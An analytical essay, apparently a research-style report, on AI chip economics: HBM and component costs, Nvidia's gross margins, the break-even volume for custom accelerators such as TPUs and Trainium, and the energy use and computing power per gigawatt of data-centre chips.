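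Epoch AI estimates that memory has since grown from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, across all AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, and the extra memory adds about $1,400 to the cost of a B200 at the same price per gigabyte.

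These figures cover only the chip and leave out research, software, networking and the rest of the server. They include the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, because Epoch AI uses the prices Nvidia pays for wafers and memory stacks, not what they cost to make.

### From cost to price

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold. The price that gives a particular margin is therefore:

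price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 75% margin, a product that costs 1 sells for 4 (1 ÷ 0.25). Nvidia's actual margins are close to this. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports revenue of $96.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $24.1 billion for the quarter to July 2026, a margin of 75.0%. The margin was 74.8% in the following quarter, to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). When margins are this high, a small change in margin means a large change in price. At 80% the same product sells for 5, and at 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027, it sells for about 3.5.

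Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's margin on a B200 is about 80%, which is higher than the company's overall margin. Part of the difference comes from lower-margin businesses such as gaming, where S&P Global (2026) puts the gross margin at 58.46%. But even if everything Nvidia sells outside data centres had that margin, the data-centre margin would be only about 76%, because data centres bring in more than 90% of revenue.

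The rest of the gap probably comes from selling whole systems. Suppose a rack contains, for each GPU, a $32,000 chip with an 80% margin and $10,000 of cables, cooling and other parts with a 50% margin. The combined margin is 73%, although Nvidia still earns 80% on the chip. Nvidia reported a lower margin in late 2025 than a year earlier and attributed the fall to its move from Hopper server boards to complete Blackwell systems. Applying the company's 75% margin to the price of a chip, or the chip's 80% to the price of a rack, therefore gives the wrong cost.

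### Who profits from a custom chip

A company that designs its own accelerator does not pay Nvidia's margin, but it usually still needs a design partner. The partner typically turns the design into a layout that a foundry can manufacture and supplies standard circuits, such as those for fast links. It often also orders the chips from the foundry and sells them to the designer at a profit. Google has long worked with Broadcom on TPUs, and Amazon uses Marvell and Alchip for Trainium, according to Epoch AI.

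The foundry and the memory makers also take their profits, as they do on an Nvidia chip. If components cost $1 and the partner's gross margin is 50%, the designer pays $2. That is half of what it would pay at Nvidia's margin but twice the production cost, and the designer must also pay its own design team. The 50% is illustrative, since neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the margin on a TPU. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12 to 13 billion for TPU chips in 2025. It derived this figure from Broadcom's disclosures, so the figure includes Broadcom's profit.

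The TPU v7 has as much memory as the B200 and almost the same 8-bit speed. If it also costs about $6,400 to produce, a 50% partner margin raises the price to $12,800, or about $5,500 per H100-equivalent. Google would then pay well under half of the B200's price for the same computing power. Outside buyers would save less, since Google presumably wants a profit too. The analyst quoted in The Straits Times, who thought TPUs were about 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs, may have been referring to the price for outside buyers.

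### Price per H100-equivalent

Few buyers or sellers publish the prices they agreed on. Even the large databases of chip sales rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI often estimates how many chips a company sold by dividing revenue by a reported average price, so calculating a price by dividing revenue by that estimate is circular and only returns the assumed price.

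The table below therefore separates company disclosures from other parties' reports and estimates. It also gives the cost of the HBM alone, at $15 per gigabyte, because this can be calculated for every chip with known memory and speed.

| Chip | Basis of the price | Status | Price per H100-equivalent | HBM per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, chip only | $30,000–40,000 each | reported | $13,000–18,000 | $1,300 |
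| Nvidia GB200, Google's order | about $15 billion for 400,000 | reported | about $15,000 | $1,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin, with networking and other equipment | $150–200 billion for 1.5 million GPUs | disclosed as a forecast | $11,000–15,000 | $500 |
| AMD MI455X | no reliable figure | – | – | $600 |
| Google TPU v7, cost to Google | B200 production cost and assumed 50% partner margin | estimated | about $5,500 | $1,200 |
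| Amazon Trainium3 | no reliable figure | – | – | $1,700 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | no reliable figure | – | – | $4,300 |

The B200 price comes from a newsletter, The Business Engineer, and is at best a typical figure. The Google order dates from August 2024. "GB200" can mean either one GPU or a module with two. If each GB200 in the order had two, Google would have paid under $19,000 per GPU, which seems too low, so the table's figure is based on one GPU per GB200.

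The Rubin row comes closest to an official price. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at a planned campus in Ohio to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring the company $150 to 200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, but the sum also covers processors, switches and other equipment, so it is a poor guide to the price of a bare chip. The first buildings are not due until Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028, so they may house a later, faster generation, which would lower the price per H100-equivalent.

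The choice of precision matters more than any of these uncertainties. At 16 bits, Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100, so the same system costs $25,000 to $33,000 per H100-equivalent of speed. The B200's lead over the H100 is about the same at both precisions, so its price per H100-equivalent stays at $13,000 to $18,000. A developer that trained entirely at 16 bits could easily pay more per unit of computation for Rubin than for the B200, although the comparison is unfair to Rubin because its price includes the network.

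The memory column shows why a slow chip with a lot of memory is hard to sell at a low price per unit of arithmetic. Trainium3, for example, needs about 40% more memory per H100-equivalent than TPU v7, though that would matter less to a company that wants the chip for serving users. The column can't be used to rank prices, because Rubin and the MI455X use a newer and probably more expensive generation of HBM, and Huawei uses its own memory, whose cost is unknown.

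### Scarce memory and packaging

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete for the HBM and advanced packaging that their AI chips need. In 2025 they used over 90% of the world's supply of both but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI, which infers that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. If Nvidia needs more dies, it can outbid makers of phone chips for TSMC's capacity, but HBM has almost no buyers outside the AI industry to outbid. The shares alone don't prove a shortage, since AI chips would use most of the HBM even if the factories had spare capacity.

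Better evidence comes from the sellers. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and demand still exceeded supply. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said she expected prices to rise further in 2027. Nvidia has tried to secure its supply years ahead, and its commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mostly for memory. Smaller chip designers presumably have to compete for what is left.

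The B200 shows how a memory shortage feeds through to prices. If HBM doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, each good chip would cost about $3,600 more to produce, including the memory lost in failed packages, and the total would be $10,000. On a chip that sells for $32,000, Nvidia would have these options:

- Keep the price at $32,000 and accept a margin of 69% instead of 80%.
- Add the extra $3,600 to the price, an increase of 11%, with a margin of 72%.
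- Keep the margin at 80%, which would take a price of $50,000.

If the partner passed on only the extra cost, a $12,800 custom chip with the same memory would cost its designer 28% more. More expensive memory therefore raises the price of custom chips by a larger percentage than the price of Nvidia's chips, even though the saving in dollars stays the same.

So far Nvidia has absorbed part of the increase. It is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices. At its forecast margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027, costs per dollar of sales would be about 14% higher than at a 75% margin. Higher prices take effect in the following quarter. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have received notice of server price increases of more than 15% in some cases. Since Nvidia expects its margin to recover only to 72% or 73%, it does not seem to plan to pass on the full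 increase plus its usual margin.

Microsoft's forecast of $190 billion in capital spending includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that memory and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as UDN's *成本高漲、毛利率往下滑 輝達證實伺服器將漲價* (2026) reports. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. Nvidia puts the five largest companies' capital spending that year at $1.3 trillion, and 68% of that would be almost $900 billion. The same article gives a forecast of $837 billion for the entire memory industry's revenue in 2026, so five customers would have to spend more in 2027 than all buyers are forecast to spend in 2026.

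### Why large buyers pay less

Epoch AI says hyperscalers pay less per chip than the average customer and allows for this when estimating how many chips each of them owns, but it doesn't say how large the discount is. Google's 2024 order doesn't show the size of the discount either. Its average of $37,500 is near the top of the range reported for a B200, but a GB200 system also includes a share of a general-purpose processor.

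Large buyers have several bargaining advantages. An order worth billions of dollars lets Nvidia commit to memory and packaging years ahead with less risk of unsold chips. Hyperscalers, unlike start-ups, can also credibly threaten to use their own chips. The terms can matter as much as the price. Nvidia has given some customers with good credit ratings longer to pay for large orders. In the quarter to July 2026, its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days.

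In a shortage, an early order is worth more than a discount. Amazon's agreement for 2 million GPUs runs until mid-2028, which gives Amazon some assurance of supply when others may have none. A company that ordered before the price increase also gets its chips at the old price. Both advantages favour buyers who can predict their needs and commit money early, mostly the largest ones.

Hyperscalers may not always get Nvidia's chips first. Nvidia doesn't publish how it allocates chips, and its sales to other data-centre customers grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. Some of those chips go to smaller cloud companies that rent them to hyperscalers, so the figures overstate the shift. But Nvidia has a reason to supply customers that have no chips of their own to switch to.

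### Are Nvidia's margins just rent?

Economists use "rent" for income above what a supplier needs to keep producing. Critics of Nvidia's prices argue that its margin is mostly rent, and that buyers pay it because they have no alternative. Nvidia replies that it sells a complete system, not just a chip. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued on the August call that the same equipment can prepare data, train models and serve users, and that it runs every major model in any cloud. He also argued that most customers lack the skills to build a similar system themselves.

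Some of this is clearly right. Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity rose from about $18 billion with Hopper to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the current generation. But the later figure covers more processors and several kinds of network, and a buyer who chose another chip would have to get much of that equipment elsewhere. The software barrier also matters, especially for small customers. Huang is less convincing when he describes many custom chips as inference-specific products for one cloud, since Google trains Gemini on TPUs.

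The value of faster deployment is easier to estimate. Nvidia says hyperscalers got Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the first Blackwell racks. If $40 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, a month of delay costs about $670 million, or 1.7% of the price. While computing power is scarce, the revenue lost in that month could be several times that. Even so, saving a month or two would justify only a modest premium. Nvidia also compared Rubin with its own earlier product, not with a TPU.

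The cost of developing the software and the chips doesn't explain the margin either. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $8.4 billion in the quarter to July 2026, less than 9% of revenue. After those expenses, its operating profit was still 66% of revenue. So any explanation of the margin has to rest on what the system is worth to customers.

It is still unclear how much of the value comes from scarcity. Huang said that demand was well above what Nvidia could supply, so the company could probably charge more and still sell everything. In that sense, it is leaving some of the rent to its customers. Memory makers are taking more of the rent by sharply raising their prices, and Nvidia's margin is falling although its software is as good as before. If the margin reflected only the quality of Nvidia's systems, the company would presumably have passed higher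 memory prices on to customers sooner.

Nvidia's advantages in software and networking would probably support a high margin in any market, but the shortage probably adds a good deal to it, especially on sales to hyperscalers that have chips of their own. A better test will come when buyers can get as many TPUs or AMD chips as they want. In November 2026 an analyst asked Kress, by then interim chief executive, whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to hold its share against custom chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that she largely sidestepped the question. Nvidia may not face that choice soon, since it expects supply to remain short until at least January 2028.

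## When it pays to design one's own chip

A custom chip costs its designer much less than one of Nvidia's, but only after the designer has spent years paying engineers, software developers and a design partner. Those costs are about the same whether the company then installs a thousand chips or a million. Designing a chip therefore pays if:

number of chips × saving per chip > cost of design, software and failed generations

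Based on the prices in the previous section, a B200 costs about $15,500 per H100-equivalent, at the middle of its reported range, and a TPU v7 probably costs Google about $5,500, so Google saves roughly $10,000 per H100-equivalent.

The fixed cost is harder to estimate. Taking a chip from design to manufacture can cost billions of dollars, according to Griffin and Ludlow's *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*. A design team is also expensive. Meta offered $800 million for the South Korean chip start-up FuriosaAI, which turned it down. This calculation assumes a fixed cost of $1 billion, an invented round figure that is probably low. A custom chip then breaks even at 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 43,000 chips as fast as the TPU v7. A cluster of that size would finish the reference run in about five months. If the fixed cost is $3 billion, the break-even point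 is 300,000 H100-equivalents.

These figures assume that the first design works, arrives on time and does as much useful work as a GPU of the same peak speed. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

| Case (fixed cost of $1 billion per design) | Saving per H100-equivalent | Break-even (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| The company drops one design in three after paying for it in full | $10,000 | 150,000 |
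| The chip arrives late and competes with Rubin, at about $13,000 | $7,500 | 133,000 |
| The chip does 70% as much useful work as the GPU | $7,600 | 131,000 |
| The chip does 50% as much useful work as the GPU | $4,500 | 222,000 |

A custom chip that does less than about 35% as much useful work as one the company could buy saves no money, however many are made. A company that spends too little on kernel engineers can easily lose more than it would by cancelling a whole generation of the chip.

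Bank of America assumes that Meta will add 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027 for about $200 billion, that chips make up 60% of that cost, and that custom chips cost about 40% less than bought ones (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). A similar calculation on those figures shows that each gigawatt of custom chips would save almost $9 billion, so a $3 billion programme would pay for itself with about a third of a gigawatt.

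These assumptions multiply to $48 billion, which is what Meta would save if all its new chips were custom, though Duprey writes that they multiply to the $8.5 billion in his title. The bank presumably assumed a custom share of about 18%, or roughly one gigawatt. That matches Meta's initial commitment to its design partner Broadcom, which Jacobs puts at one gigawatt in *Meta doubles down on custom AI chips with Broadcom deal through 2029*.

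### How Google reached the volume

Google had enough work to justify a custom chip before it designed one. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and other engineers behind the first TPU, describes the chip's origin. In 2013, Google forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would double the computing its data centres needed. The engineers designed and deployed the chip in 15 months, and it was in use by 2015. It could run trained models but not train them. On Google's own workloads, it was 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processors and GPUs of the time.

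A new custom chip could hardly repeat that gain, because GPUs now have their own matrix circuits. Today most of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, which pays off only at high volume. Google gets that volume from its own products, including search and the Gemini models it trains and serves on TPUs.

Sales for use in other companies' buildings began in 2026. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories and financial firms, among others. Google delivered the first ones to customers' data centres in the second quarter, according to Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. It did not name the buyers, but several large customers are now known:

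- Anthropic is to get about a million TPU v7s for sites that it controls, some 400,000 of them directly from Broadcom, as ServerNews' *Глава Amazon допустил продажу собственных чипов сторонним заказчикам* reports. That order alone is more than 20 times the break-even volume. Anthropic also has an option to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, according to The Straits Times.
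- Meta already runs TPUs in its own data centres. In December it was close to leasing more, both from Google Cloud and from Crux AI, a company backed by Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet. TMTPost's *Meta据悉接近达成协议，拟从谷歌与黑石合资企业租赁AI芯片*, which relays unnamed sources, puts the Crux AI deal at about 375 megawatts and tens of billions of dollars.
- Oracle will offer TPUs to its own cloud customers from 2027.

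OpenAI may be the next company to buy Google's AI chips. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* first reported the plan, citing one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg followed, also citing a single unnamed source, in an article The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*. The final terms were not known, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

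Bloomberg Intelligence estimates TPU sales at $12 billion in 2026 and forecasts more than $135 billion by 2028. Both figures include related hardware and software but leave out TPUs that customers use through Google Cloud. Sales would have to grow more than elevenfold in two years, although Google says it has already contracted out every available TPU. The forecast also depends heavily on a few customers. Anthropic would account for more than a quarter of the 2028 figure if it used its whole option in equal yearly amounts, but the option doesn't oblige it to buy anything. Even $135 billion a year would be only slightly more than Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

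### Trainium, Maia, Jalapeño and MTIA

Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta are at very different stages with their own chips.

| Chip | Main work | Known deployment | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | training and serving | about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in one cluster for Anthropic; Trainium3 shipping since early 2026 | Trainium4 |
| Microsoft Maia | serving | Maia 200 in Microsoft's Iowa cloud region | several gigawatts, from 2027 |
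| OpenAI Jalapeño | serving | samples in the laboratory | gigawatt-scale sites, beginning in 2026 |
| Meta MTIA | content ranking, then serving | hundreds of thousands of chips | one gigawatt at first, then several |

**Trainium** is the largest of the four. Anthropic has been its main outside user, and OpenAI has since made a large commitment. In Amazon's account of its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy put customers' commitments to Trainium at over $225 billion. He also said that Trainium2 gives about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which would mean spending about 23% less for the same work. Trainium3 improves on Trainium2's price-performance by 30% to 40%, but that figure doesn't measure its lead over newer GPUs.

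*AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip business reached an annual revenue rate of more than $25 billion by the summer. That figure includes Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors and its Nitro chips as well as Trainium. A better measure of the programme's value is Jassy's forecast, relayed by ServerNews, that Trainium will save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. If Trainium saves $10,000 per H100-equivalent, saving $20 billion would take 2 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 1.6 million Trainium3 chips. That volume is large but not implausible for a company that plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in two years.

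Microsoft expected to launch its Maia 200 chip in mid-2025 but launched it in January 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* attributes the delay to design changes that OpenAI wanted, instability in simulations and the departure of chip designers. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers about 30% better performance per dollar than the previous generation of hardware in its fleet, but buying newer GPUs would have provided some of that gain anyway. Microsoft still wants Maia to become the main system for serving its own products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners doubt the main efficiency claim in the announcement of that plan.

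**Jalapeño** is the newest and least proven. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced it in June as a chip for serving language models. They said they had taken it from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. Chips of this kind usually need two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said that early samples cut the cost of serving by about half compared with a typical AI GPU, but his company sells the chip and nobody outside the project has confirmed the figure. In late October, OpenAI still planned to start using Jalapeño before the end of the year.

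**MTIA** has the longest production record after Trainium, but much of that work is unrelated to language models. Meta introduced the chip in 2023, and the MTIA 300 helps train the systems that rank posts and recommend content on its platforms. Later versions are for generative AI, and Meta plans to release one about every six months, according to Techzine's *Meta shifts to AI inference with its future chips*. The MTIA 400 had finished laboratory tests by March 2026, and the 450 and 500 are due in 2027. In July, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Meta would put an MTIA chip into production in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*).

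Meta tried to develop a chip for training frontier models, code-named Olympus, but cancelled it in February 2026. The chip came from the start-up Rivos, which Meta had bought along with more than 400 of its employees. Clubic's *Trop complexe*, relaying The Information, reports that Olympus used an architecture similar to Nvidia's, which is more flexible than MTIA's but harder to design. Meta had planned to finish the design in late 2026 and start production in mid-2027 at the earliest. But the chip's training software was less stable than Nvidia's, the chip used too much power, and manufacturing it in large numbers looked risky.

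김 reports in *메타, 엔비디아·AMD 이어 구글과도 AI칩 계약…자체칩개발은 난항* that Meta executives also feared falling behind OpenAI and Google if the company's models had to wait for the chip. The break-even formula omits this risk. If a serving chip is late, a company pays more for GPUs in the meantime, but a late training chip can delay its next model. This is probably why three of these four programmes concentrate on serving, although Meta's finance chief said in March that the company still aims to develop processors that can train AI models.

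Clubic reports that Meta also dropped a chip called Iris, while 김 reports that Meta scrapped only one version of it. 김's account is more likely, since Griffin and Ludlow identify Iris as the MTIA 400, which Meta was preparing to deploy a few weeks later.

### Do custom chips favour incumbents?

The argument that they do rests on the break-even condition. The table divides the hypothetical $1 billion across different numbers of chips and adds the $5,500 purchase cost of each H100-equivalent.

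| H100-equivalents per generation | Fixed cost per unit | Total per unit | Compared with $15,500 for a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $50,000 | $55,500 | 3.6 times as much |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $15,500 | the same |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 | about half |
| 2,000,000 | $500 | $6,000 | 39% |

Designing its own chip would not make financial sense for a developer that needed only 20,000 H100s, although that many would have been enough to train many of 2026's frontier models. A company that designs its own chip and installs 2 million of them gets about two and a half times as many chips for its money as one that buys from Nvidia. It can spend the savings on larger experiments or cheaper products, which can attract more users and increase its need for chips. Incumbents also have steady work, such as search and content ranking, that keeps the chips in use when no model needs training.

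Volume alone is not enough, though. Meta buys chips on the scale of Google and Amazon and still could not produce a training chip. The fixed cost may be falling. Broadcom works for Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it can reuse standard circuits and experience across customers and recover part of the cost through its margin on each chip. If such help and AI design tools brought the fixed cost down to $300 million, a company would break even at 30,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's nine months are a sign that this may be happening, but OpenAI already had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its case does not show that a small company could make its own chip.

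More importantly, a developer doesn't need its own chip if it can buy someone else's custom chip. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimates that Google sells TPUs for 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs. If that holds for equal computing power, the buyer would pay $10,850 per H100-equivalent, compared with $15,500 for a B200. The buyer would then get $4,650 of the $10,000 that the custom design saves, and Google would get $5,350. The buyer wouldn't have to pay for the design, although it may still need to adapt its software.

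Amazon also decided by October to sell its Trainium chips outside its own cloud, after Jassy said in the summer that there was a "real chance" of doing so. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

So far the savings from custom chips have mostly spread to other very large companies. Jump Trading, a smaller buyer, has thousands of TPUs, and Oracle's cloud may bring them to many more customers from 2027. But a small developer can't buy a TPU that Google has already promised to Anthropic, however low the price. While chips are scarce, selling custom chips probably most helps the few companies that can sign multibillion-dollar contracts. If supply catches up with demand, Google and Amazon would have to compete for ordinary customers too, and the savings would be much more likely to reach them.

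### Why Google sells to rivals

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all compete with Gemini, and Google can't use the TPUs that go into their data centres. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was to allocate the chips it needs to compete at the frontier, and Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or to rent out. He has not publicly explained why it sells the rest to competitors.

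The simplest explanation for Google selling TPUs to rivals is profit. If Google refused, a rival would buy Nvidia's chips instead, so Google would give up perhaps $5,350 per H100-equivalent and do the rival little harm. This argument is weaker in a shortage, when the rival might not find other chips and Google could use every TPU itself. But Google may not have the buildings and power to run them all. Customers like Anthropic provide their own sites, so Google can earn money from chips it might otherwise be unable to run.

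Spreading the fixed cost over more chips is a less convincing motive. At 2 million H100-equivalents, the hypothetical $1 billion adds only $500 to each, and doubling the volume would save $250 of that. Spreading the cost matters more now that Google offers four versions of the TPU, since each needs its own engineering and sells in smaller numbers.

Orders from outside customers may help more with supply. Large orders from Anthropic and others let Google reserve memory and packaging capacity years ahead, as Nvidia does. Some of that capacity would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

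Google also has a stake in at least one of these rivals, as a major investor in Anthropic. That investment can't explain sales to Meta or a possible sale to OpenAI.

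## Three measures of energy use

Electricity is a small part of what it costs to run an AI chip, yet a company with plenty of chips and money may still be unable to use them because its data centre can't get enough power. How much an inefficient chip matters depends on which of these one measures:

- energy per operation, the electricity a chip uses for one FLOP;
- energy as a share of cost, the electricity bill compared with everything else the owner pays for;
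- computing power per gigawatt, the amount of computation a site can do with a fixed supply of electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A chip that uses twice as much electricity per FLOP as its rival may raise a developer's costs by 10% or less, but halve the amount of computation a data centre can do when it is using all its available power.

### From the chip to the whole site

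A watt is one joule per second, so for a single chip:

energy per FLOP = power ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

At 700 watts and the 396 teraFLOP per second assumed for the reference run, an H100 uses about 1.8 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. Higher utilisation lowers the figure, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power.

GPUs take only about 41% of the power at data centres that use Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates. General-purpose processors, links and other parts inside the servers raise the power to 1.53 times what the GPUs draw. Other computing equipment and the switches between servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, for a total of 2.44 times the GPUs' draw. The estimate comes mostly from design specifications at full load, and real sites differ, particularly in how they cool their chips.

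Chips also seldom draw their full rated power throughout a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPUs average 75% of it and TPUs 43%. The electricity bill depends on this average, but the grid connection has to cover the peak, so 2.44 is the better figure for sizing the connection. For the energy a run consumes on GPUs, 75% of 2.44 is about 1.8, so the rounder figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, roughly twice the chips' rated power, works well.

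The electricity for a training run is then:

energy = chip-hours × rated power × overhead

The reference run on H100s would use 350 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 2, or about 490 million kilowatt-hours (490 gigawatt-hours). The electricity would cost about $29 million at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need a power connection of about 170 megawatts for the 146 days of the run.

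In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) compares the energy used to train Grok 4, the model behind the reference run, to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That presumably counts all their energy, including fuel for transport and industry. If we count only home electricity, 490 gigawatt-hours would supply about 46,000 households for a year, at Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day each.

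### Electricity as a share of cost

With the overhead included, an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 8.4 cents an hour at the same electricity price. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $34,000 when the H100 came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is 78 cents an hour. Electricity adds about 11% to the cost of the chip alone, and a smaller percentage to the combined cost of the chip, servers, buildings and financing.

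Cottier and colleagues reached a similar result for 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023. They added the cost of electricity for each final training run to the hardware value the run used up, and found that electricity averaged 9% of the total. For four models they also estimated the cost of staff and experiments, which reduced electricity's share to 2% to 6%.

The share is no higher for current equipment. A site that draws a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $526 million, or 1.3% of the roughly $40 billion that Nvidia earns from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment. Five years of electricity would cost $2.6 billion, less than the $4 billion a buyer would save with a 10% discount from Nvidia.

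This is why buyers have accepted chips that draw more and more power. A GB200 draws 1,200 watts, 500 more than an H100, but SemiAnalysis calculates that the operating cost per GPU is "not that much higher". Since each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast at 16 bits, the reference run would take 139 million chip-hours and use about 330 gigawatt-hours. That saves roughly $9 million on electricity, which hardly matters to a company spending billions on chips.

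### Which chips do most per watt

The table gives peak 8-bit teraFLOP per second per watt for the chip alone and for the rack or larger system it comes in. The system figures exclude cooling and building losses, which would lower them further.

| Chip | Chip alone | Whole system | Source of the power figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.8 | – | rated power |
| Nvidia GB200 | 4.2 | 2.7 | chip power × 1.53 for the rack |
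| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 3.6 | – | rated power |
| Nvidia Rubin | 9.7 | – | pre-launch report of 1,800 watts |
| AMD MI455X | under 10 | under 5.9 | reported minimums for chip and rack |
| Google TPU v7 | – | about 4.2 | Google's "nearly 10 megawatts" for a pod of 9,216 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 1.1 | analysts' estimate for CloudMatrix 384 |

The TPU figure may not cover the same equipment as the others. Cottier and colleagues found that much older TPUs drew 43% of their rated power. If newer TPUs also draw less than half of theirs, they may do better than a comparison of ratings suggests. Trainium3 and the Cerebras chip are missing because their makers' figures aren't comparable.

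A chip's age seems to affect its energy efficiency more than whether it is a GPU or a systolic array. The TPU v7 is more efficient than a GB200 rack, but AMD's newer GPU may be more efficient still. A slower chip can also be more efficient than a faster one. In October 2024, the most efficient 16-bit accelerator in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) was Meta's MTIA, which is far slower than the H100 but reached up to 2.1 teraFLOP per second per watt, compared with the H100's 1.4.

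The comparison also depends on precision. At 16 bits, Rubin performs about 2.2 teraFLOP per second per watt, hardly more than the GB200's 2.1. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Peak arithmetic can't explain a gain that large, since the table shows a factor of less than three even at 8 bits. Nvidia presumably measured a serving workload on which Rubin's memory and links also help.

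Estimates of the long-term trend vary. Epoch AI found in 2024 that leading chips become 40% more efficient each year, doubling in efficiency about every two years. Its recent overview of AI chips also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In an older analysis, it found a doubling every three years, or 26% a year.

The record for computing power at a data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for electrical power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. These rates equal growth of about 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year, so computing power per watt has grown by about 43% a year. This rough check supports the faster estimate, though it covers only a few sites over two years.

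Efficiency gains of this size have not stopped electricity use from growing. Computing per dollar has improved about as fast as computing per watt, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws roughly the same power, and total power demand rises with spending. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would have taken about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand.

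### What one gigawatt can run

If a site's electricity supply is fixed, its owner can install chips only until they use it up:

computing power = electricity supply × (peak speed ÷ rated power) ÷ overhead

A chip with twice the speed per watt therefore gives twice the computing power. For a one-gigawatt site and an overhead of 2.44, the H100 and the GB200 compare like this at 16 bits:

| | H100 | GB200 |
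|---|---|---|
| Site power per chip | 1.71 kW | 2.93 kW |
| Chips the site can run | 585,000 | 342,000 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 585,000 | 863,000 |
| Time for the reference run | 25 days | 17 days |

The GB200s do 47% more work with the same amount of power. An owner using H100s would need another 475 megawatts to do as much work, even if the H100s were free.

More power can be very hard to get. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, wait up to seven years for it, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States generates enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. How long a site waits depends partly on permits and grid rules.

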